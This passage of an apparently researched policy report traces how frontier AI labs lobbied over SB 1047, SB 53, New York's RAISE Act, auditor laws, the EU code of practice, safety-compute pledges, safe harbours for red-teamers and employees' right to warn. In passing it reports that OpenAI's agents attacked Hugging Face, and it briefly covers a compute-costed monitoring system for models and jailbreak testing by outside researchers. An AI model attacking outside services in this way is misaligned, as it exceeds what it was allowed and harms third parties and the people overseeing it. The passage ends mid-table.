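Altman and Brockman's memo left open who would enforce a limit. Two years earlier, three advocacy groups had proposed an answer by sponsoring a California bill that the state's attorney general could enforce against every large lab. The labs could ignore an open letter, but to avoid a law they had to persuade legislators to change or reject it. Several did this in letters that are now public, so readers can compare what a lab asked for with what it got.

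### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in early 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety), the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. As it stood in June, after that vote, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

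The spring version of the bill required a developer to determine that a model would be safe before starting to train it. A coalition of trade groups objected to this requirement in a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). By June, the bill instead required precautions before training and an assessment before release.

Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol naming the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of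 such harm. From 2028 it would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

The certificate would have given a third-party auditor something close to a veto, since the auditor could have held up a release by refusing to issue it. The bill also had no competitor clause. Its trigger, "unreasonable risk", was vague, but a court would have had the final say on what it meant.

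Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted if there was harm or an imminent threat to the public.

The committee called these requirements "not onerous" and noted that they broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If so, the bill would have required little new work from the labs. Its main effect would have been that the labs were no longer the only judges of whether they followed those procedures.

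### What the four labs asked for

Google and Meta objected in June. Google's Alice Friend told legislators that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a Politico newsletter. Meta's Rob Sherman said the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on providers of open-source models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

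Meta had a particular reason to worry about the bill's effect on open models, because anyone can download the weights of its Llama models and Meta can't recall the copies. The committee had tried to address this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But developers could still have been liable for what others did with a model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open-source AI and were not frontier labs, also asked Wiener for changes to protect the open-source community.

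OpenAI waited until 21 August, after Wiener had amended the bill, to oppose it outright. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation (OpenAI, 2024). He warned that companies might leave California. He thought states could handle issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring.

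OpenAI's main objection was to a state writing such a law at all, so no amendment could have met it. The objection is reasonable in principle, since a biological weapon made with a Californian model could kill people anywhere. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill. Kwon pointed to a bill that would have given congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with the labs.

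By contrast, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes. It accepted that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It wanted the law to require every large developer to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but to let each company decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to it.

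### The August amendments

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin listed them for his employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares them with Anthropic's main requests.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August amendments did |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only against a lab that fails to publish or follow a safety plan, lies about it or poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but left the attorney general able to seek court orders earlier |
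| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it and gave its main duties to an existing state agency |
| Let courts consider the quality of a lab's plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Have labs publish redacted plans instead of filing them with the state | Adopted, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Remove a rule requiring uniform prices for AI models and computing power | Adopted |
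| Exempt anyone who modifies an existing model for less than $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater | Adopted, with a limit of $10 million |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | Stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept the checks |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |

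Anthropic was not solely responsible for these changes. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rule to feedback from start-ups as well as larger companies, and the fine-tuning exemption to the needs of open-source developers. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements after critics linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to prison for releasing a harmful model. Wiener called that claim false, but he had reason to drop the clause because it was costing the bill support.

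The limit on penalties before any harm occurs is the change most clearly due to Anthropic. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that the company proposed it. According to Calvin, the amendment went further than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a lab for lying about its safety plan, but the amended bill would have imposed no civil penalty for a lie that caused no harm or imminent threat. The attorney general could still have asked a court to make the lab comply.

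The bill's auditing requirements also became weaker, though Anthropic's list of changes did not include this. In June the bill required a certificate before release. By late August, labs had to commission audits but could ignore the recommendations, as Anthropic (2024) explained in a second letter. In that letter, Anthropic was still concerned that ambiguous rules might distract auditors from the bill's core safety aims.

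Anthropic's second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, has the same date as OpenAI's. Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version, and thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It agreed with OpenAI that national security might best be handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time. The two labs had similar information about the risks but reached opposite conclusions about the bill.

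A coalition of trade groups remained opposed. In a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), it said that the amendments did not address most of its core concerns, particularly developers' liability for models that others built on theirs. The sponsors had therefore made substantial concessions without gaining the support of most of the industry.

### Whether liability could replace rules

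Anthropic's July proposal relied on deterrence. Nobody knew yet which safeguards worked, so a state agency that prescribed them could lock the industry into poor ones. A company that expected to pay for a catastrophe would have a reason to find good safeguards, and could use knowledge that regulators lacked. Anthropic could cite its own experience, because it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to a product.

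The proposal works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage and would certainly be found liable. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A lab that responded only to liability would refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would gain $3 billion a year on balance. If courts might fail to prove what caused the disaster, the lab's incentive is even smaller.

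Insurance, or a larger penalty for dangerous conduct that has not yet caused harm, would reduce this gap. In August, Anthropic mentioned insurance and private regulators as possibilities. It also warned that transparency alone would leave weak companies facing "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval", and that warning became relevant a year later.

### The veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom had until 30 September to decide (Crouse, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, 2024). Current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged him to sign. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google;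 Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

Kwon's letter cited Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation who opposed the bill, some of whom had taken the rare step of asking Newsom to veto it. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported some provisions but opposed the bill as a whole.

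Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it would impose stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. None of the four labs made this its main complaint. Anthropic thought the size threshold usefully exempted smaller companies, and OpenAI objected to state regulation in general.

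SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass casualties, and the largest models were the most likely to provide the abilities needed to cause them. Newsom had a point that a small model can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on it, but he could have signed this bill and asked for another to cover such cases. His stated reason doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered, but the veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta the outcome they wanted. Anthropic's amendments had weakened the bill before the veto.

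### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which at first protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, after an expert group convened by Newsom recommended more transparency, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and, from 2030, to undergo annual independent audits. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose first draft also required annual audits. The New York legislature dropped the audits before passing the bill in June 2025.

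| Clause | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None | Yes | None |
| Highest penalty for one violation | $10 million | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

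California's legislators removed the audit clause in early September, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Anthropic was the first major developer to do so. The timing is consistent with a bargain but doesn't prove one, since business groups had long opposed compulsory audits and Anthropic had not asked legislators to drop them in its 2024 letters. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to have California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

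The final version of SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Large developers must publish a safety framework, whose contents they choose, and the state can penalise them for breaking or misrepresenting it. The law creates no new regulator and usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested. However, it omits the shared liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. It therefore relies mostly on public disapproval, which Anthropic had warned would be a soft incentive, though a lab can no longer quietly abandon its published framework.

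Anthropic may have been right to endorse it. Amodei describes transparency laws as a first step, because the evidence they produce could help in writing better laws later. But this is a weaker position than the one in his August 2024 letter, where he called incentives to make safety plans effective "essential" alongside transparency.

New York at first kept more of SB 1047. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 set its penalties as percentages, which would have come to the same amounts for the cheapest model it covered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that he worried the New York bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies.

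Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the release ban and cut the penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. Clark had objected publicly, but Hochul had also said she wanted one standard across the two states, which better explains why she replaced most of the text and not only the penalties. Amodei now lists the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

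### The return of audits

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a provision that California and New York had dropped. Amodei includes it among the laws that Anthropic supported. The labs had therefore accepted state-mandated audits about two years after the fight over SB 1047, though they had not accepted giving auditors the power to delay a release.

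On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit a company's compliance with state AI laws. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier of auditors that the state designates as "independent verification organizations". OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

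Neither law makes a lab hire an auditor. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit to operate in California, according to the text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation has to report annually on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what its audits found. It can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

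SB 813 changed substantially after Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. In the original version, private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and certified developers would have had a complete defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) called this an "immunity shield" and warned that immunity discourages careful planning. The sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. The bill would have let each certifier audit its own independence.

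Suppose a certified model gives faulty instructions that cause a factory fire, and the owner sues the developer. Under the first draft, the developer could normally end the case by showing its certificate. By May 2025 the certificate only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025), so the owner could still win by proving otherwise. The final law drops that presumption and makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which probably means that a court can weigh it with the other evidence.

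The labs had no obvious reason to request this cut, since they would have been the main beneficiaries of the shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had opposed the first draft, as had the state's Chamber of Commerce. Removing the shield protected the public's right to sue but also removed most of the certifiers' power. Under the first draft, a certifier that found a model unsafe could have withdrawn the certificate and exposed the developer to lawsuits, which might have worried a lab more than a critical report does. But a lenient certifier could also have protected the developer of a dangerous product.

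On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order bringing forward the deadlines for both laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). In the same order, he asked for advice by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier labs and on a government-verified "kill switch". Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required every developer of a large model to be able to shut it down.

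### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the labs whether or not they agree. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to comply, and its chapter on safety and security covers the models that regulators presume to pose systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the act.

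Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to doing their own tests. A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searched early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means the shortage reduces what the labs have to do. The evaluators advise and can't block a release. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission make a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

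Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, accepting outside evaluation but rejecting the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta is still bound by the act, which limits what a lab can gain by declining the code. Voluntary promises in the United States aren't backed by a comparable law.

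### OpenAI's three positions on licensing

Altman told a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. This was stricter than SB 1047, which the Assembly committee took care to distinguish from a licensing scheme. Under his proposal, a public body would have decided whether a lab could do this work and could have stopped it.

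Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He was worried about losing the race with China. In September 2026, on the day Newsom signed the auditing laws, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements.

OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules and can fairly say that it never supported licensing by states. That doesn't explain its change between 2023 and 2025, because both hearings were about federal policy. In 2023 Congress was unlikely to create a licensing agency soon, so a lab could endorse one at little risk. By 2025 OpenAI had more to lose from a delay, and the new administration was hostile to regulation. The September 2026 request followed OpenAI's accident with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it may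 reflect a real change of mind about the danger. But requirements based on capability could mean anything from a published test to a licence, and OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 didn't commit it to hiring an auditor.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, praised Amodei's essay of 30 November but noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block a dangerous model unless it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In June, Amodei had called for a power to block releases without requiring the harm to be imminent. The October limit is closer to the exception for imminent, catastrophic risks that Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024.

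Bullock didn't believe the explanation he attributed to Anthropic, that the draft was a mistake. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws and said he would be glad to be wrong. In the essay, Amodei promised to make legislation one of his top priorities and to leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections, which would reverse part of the October draft. Bullock proposed an easy test in which someone would write the bill Amodei had described and see whether Anthropic supported it.

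### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which none of the labs had negotiated, would permanently forbid AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

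The bill is the closest legal counterpart to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, but it is stricter because its ban has no provision for ending once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. A government department would make the decisions, and a lab would get no exemption if its rivals continued, though the bill would make international agreements a goal of US policy. The definition is the hardest part because AI already outperforms most people at many tasks. The department would have to decide what counts as a "broad range", and a strict reading could cover models that companies already sell.

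Current employees of two labs backed the bill in a personal capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

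The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' gains in the November midterms may help, but President Trump could still veto it. The federal bill that a lab's lobbyists were promoting that autumn would have left the government with much less power.

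## Three requests that would not have delayed a model

Most of the requests the labs resisted would or could have delayed a model, which fits the labs' explanation that they fear losing ground to rivals. But outsiders also asked for more safety research, protection for independent testers, and freedom for lab staff to warn the public. None of these would have delayed a release, so a lab that objected only to delay should have found them easy to accept.

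### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it described as comparable to funding for AI capabilities. *Science* published the final version, with 25 authors, on 20 May 2024.

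"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, but the paper argued that many safety problems would not be solved that way and needed dedicated research. Without that research, a developer would have to either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind competitors willing to take the risk.

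Their long list of problems included understanding how models work internally, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Such a broad list makes the one-third target easier to reach, because a lab can count work it would have done anyway. They also named nobody to check the figure and set no deadline. No frontier lab appears to have publicly adopted the target.

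### OpenAI's own 20%

OpenAI had already made a narrower promise in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI disbanded the roughly 25-person team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

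These sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence in the company, though one said it had existed from the start.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, so it gave no reason for the shortfall. In their reply to Leike's criticism, Altman and Brockman described an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work about future ones. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it isn't what OpenAI had promised to fund.

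On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made in July 2023, but the new version no longer reserved a share for work on superintelligence, and tests and filters for products already on sale could count toward the 20%. It could also amount to more compute, since it wasn't limited to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

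ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy pages, found the 20% figure still on an OpenAI page in May 2026 and noted that the page described no way of measuring it. The page may have been out of date.

Under the four-part test, OpenAI's pledge needed no trigger because it applied from the start. But OpenAI was the only judge of whether it kept the pledge, faced no penalty for falling short, and could back out at each quarterly budget review. OpenAI weakened a pledge that it had written itself and that would not have required it to hold back any product.

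### Why the percentages don't compare

The third that Bengio and colleagues asked for can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, because theirs was a share of research budgets, which include salaries, and OpenAI's was a share of only the compute it had secured by a certain date. Nobody told the Superalignment team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

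Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in its first year and doubles the amount every year, so it has 800 in the fourth year and 1,500 over all four years. It uses 75% of its compute for research, and research compute stands in for its research budget. The table shows how much compute would go to safety under each promise.

| Promise | Year 1 | Year 4 | All four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
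| A third of research compute | 25 | 200 | 375 | 25% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5% |
| 5% of the first year's amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1% |

The first three promises look similar in the first year. By the fourth year, the largest is worth ten times as much as the third. A company growing this fast could therefore keep a 20% pledge on compute "secured to date" while giving safety a steadily shrinking share of its chips.

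The 75% assumption is plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's accounts showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Some of that was presumably internal use rather than research, so a third of the research budget might be well under 25% of the lab's compute.

OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new system for monitoring its models uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running of models) that it monitors. If the lab in the example monitored 100 of its 800 units in the fourth year, the system would use 20 units, or 2.5% of the total. OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders can't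 calculate the percentage for OpenAI itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the system.

Monitoring also doesn't show anyone how to train a better-behaved model, though it is valuable for catching bad behaviour in an existing one. The researchers who asked for a third wanted to fund work on unsolved problems.

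Heath (2026) wrote that month in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI did prioritise safety and alignment work when it moved jobs into its more secure research environments, but restricting one dangerous model didn't automatically free compute for safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the week after 7 August, when the company tightened the rules for its Astra model.

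The compute that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount they used on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI didn't break down the work on other models, so some of it may have been safety research. OpenAI thought researchers had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. A lab that wants more compute to go to safety research has to reserve it for that purpose.

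### What a safety budget would cost

A spending target never blocks a finished model, but it could slow the next one, depending on whether the compute comes from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist, compares the two. In the paper's starting case, capabilities research gets 50% of a lab's compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

If the lab had to devote a third of its research compute to safety, it could take the extra compute from capabilities research or from customers. Taking it from capabilities research would raise safety from 5% to about 18% of the lab's compute and cut capabilities research by about a quarter. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress would be about 14% slower. Taking it from customers would leave capabilities research at 50% of the lab's compute, so safety would have to rise to 25% to make up a third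 of research. New abilities would arrive on their original dates, but the lab would have about 44% less compute to sell. A lab short of chips therefore had a commercial reason to refuse the request even if its rivals were making no progress.

In Gan's model, a lab should also spend more of its safety compute at the beginning, because safety knowledge gained early protects people during everything that follows. Under one possible reading, OpenAI's pledge would instead have put most of the compute in the fourth year. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, early spending lowers it to 51% and reduces the services customers receive by 11.5%. These probabilities come from assumptions about risk and aren't forecasts, but the argument for spending early doesn't depend on their exact size.

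A lab could also meet a target by relabelling its work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research and that legitimate safety work can advance capabilities. An auditor checking a one-third target would face the same uncertain cases as one checking Larsen and Dean's 15% limit on capabilities work, except that here the lab would gain by calling a project safety research when it was both.

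### A safe harbour for outside testers

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements with the labs. Other people who want to test a model for dangerous behaviour often have only an ordinary customer account, which requires them to accept the lab's terms of use. Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to get it to do what those terms forbid.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments to protect these testers. (Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest if the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for that research.

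Suppose a university chemist wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent. She writes 2,000 increasingly devious prompts, but after she sends the first 300, the lab suspends her account because its automatic filters can't distinguish her from someone planning an attack. She can't finish the study, and if she publishes the trick that worked, the lab could accuse her of breaking its terms. The technical safe harbour would let her finish the study, and the legal one would let her publish without worrying about a lawsuit. She needs both, because a promise not to sue wouldn't restore her access to the model.

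Software companies have long had safe harbour policies for people who report security flaws, and in 2024 some AI labs did too. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to decide, "at the sole discretion" of the company, whether a researcher had acted in good faith. They thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that the company not make that decision.

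So Meta and Anthropic had the trigger, which was good-faith research, and the consequence, but they still decided what counted as good faith. This defeats much of the purpose, because the chemist can't know before she starts whether her work will qualify, and the company decides after it has seen whether her results are embarrassing. Even if the company never abuses that power, a cautious university lawyer might tell her not to begin.

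Labs have a legitimate worry about the technical half. If a lab promised never to close a researcher's account, real attackers would claim to be researchers, and with biological weapons a single impostor could do serious harm. This could justify checking people before giving them wider access, for example by asking a university or non-profit to vouch for them. It's a much weaker reason for letting the company alone judge good faith, since an independent reviewer could look at the same prompts and paper.

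Anthropic's bug bounty for jailbreaks partly overlaps with the proposed safe harbour, but a company that runs a bounty chooses which flaws qualify. For example, a programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks might not help someone investigating whether a chatbot gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers. The safe harbour was meant to protect research that the company had not asked for.

A legal safe harbour would not delay any release and would use almost no compute. A lab would give up some control over what outsiders discover and publish about its products.

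### The right to warn

Lab employees know far more than outside testers, but their contracts can stop them from sharing what they know. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

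The signatories argued that labs had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles, in summary:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with shares or other benefits they have already earned.
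2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle had the most success, largely because OpenAI's exit agreements had already embarrassed the company. According to Kahn, departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it or even mentioned that the clause existed. When the news site Vox exposed these terms in May 2024, Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. He offered to change the agreement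 of any former employee who was worried. After the letter came out, Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported that OpenAI said it had reversed the policy, and Altman wrote in his post on 1 August that it had voided the terms in May.

OpenAI therefore gave way before the thirteen signed their letter, because of reporting on the terms that former staff faced. Two of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already left the company. In October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. That promise is close to the first half of the principle, but Anthropic can revise the policy.

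Labs and legislators adopted part of the second principle. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave staff an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company was breaking the policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. Neither provides the independent organisation the signatories wanted, which would matter most when a complaint is about the people who run the internal channel.

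The labs' internal rules were also hard to compare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that, of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit terms. Publishing such a policy doesn't reveal trade secrets or slow research, so competition can't explain why the other companies did not publish theirs in full.

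The third principle is the hardest to assess, because a company can say it welcomes criticism without changing anything. Some employees have criticised their labs openly and kept their jobs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who publicly backed the Sanders bill in 2026. But the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn said it had punished them for speaking out, though the company gave a different reason. OpenAI also requires Apollo Research to involve it when an unapproved employee makes contact, which is the opposite of an anonymous route to an independent body.

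The signatories themselves left a broad exception in the third principle. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets "appropriately", and a lab could call nearly anything worth warning about a trade secret, such as a model's test results or the state of its security.

The signatories tried to deal with this in the fourth principle, which covers confidential information. Employees could disclose it, but they would have to avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and, once a lab had an adequate anonymous process, use that first. But the signatories didn't say who would decide whether the process had failed. The employee would probably decide, and a company that had just been through a leak would have good reason to disagree.

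OpenAI's change to its exit terms and Anthropic's 2024 promise both concern criticism, so neither covers publishing a company's documents. A lab's obvious objection is the reason OpenAI gave for the three dismissals, that staff have to follow the rules on sensitive information. This objection is stronger than it would be in most industries, because a document that proves a model is dangerous might also explain how to misuse it or help a rival copy it.

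SB 53 partly implements the fourth principle. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over the matter, even if the danger breaks no law. That addresses the signatories' complaint about ordinary whistleblower protection. But this part of the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. An engineer on the sales team who found a falsified test report would have to rely on other laws.

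European Union law comes closer to protecting employees who go public. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and the directive can protect a person who goes public after official reports have brought no adequate response. The directive sets the conditions and a court can apply them, so the lab doesn't decide whether the other channels have failed. But the protection depends on a breach of the act, so an employee who warned the public about a danger that European law permits would still be in the position the thirteen signatories described in 2024.

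## What decided the outcomes

Labs also resisted parts of the requests to protect independent testers and to let staff warn the public, though they could have done either without delaying any model. The table lists these requests alongside the ones that would have caused delays.

| Request | Who asked | Part loosened | Main reason the labs gave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joint six-month pause (2023) | Future of Life Institute | Declined | Rivals would carry on | No lab joined one, but OpenAI and Anthropic have halted some work alone |
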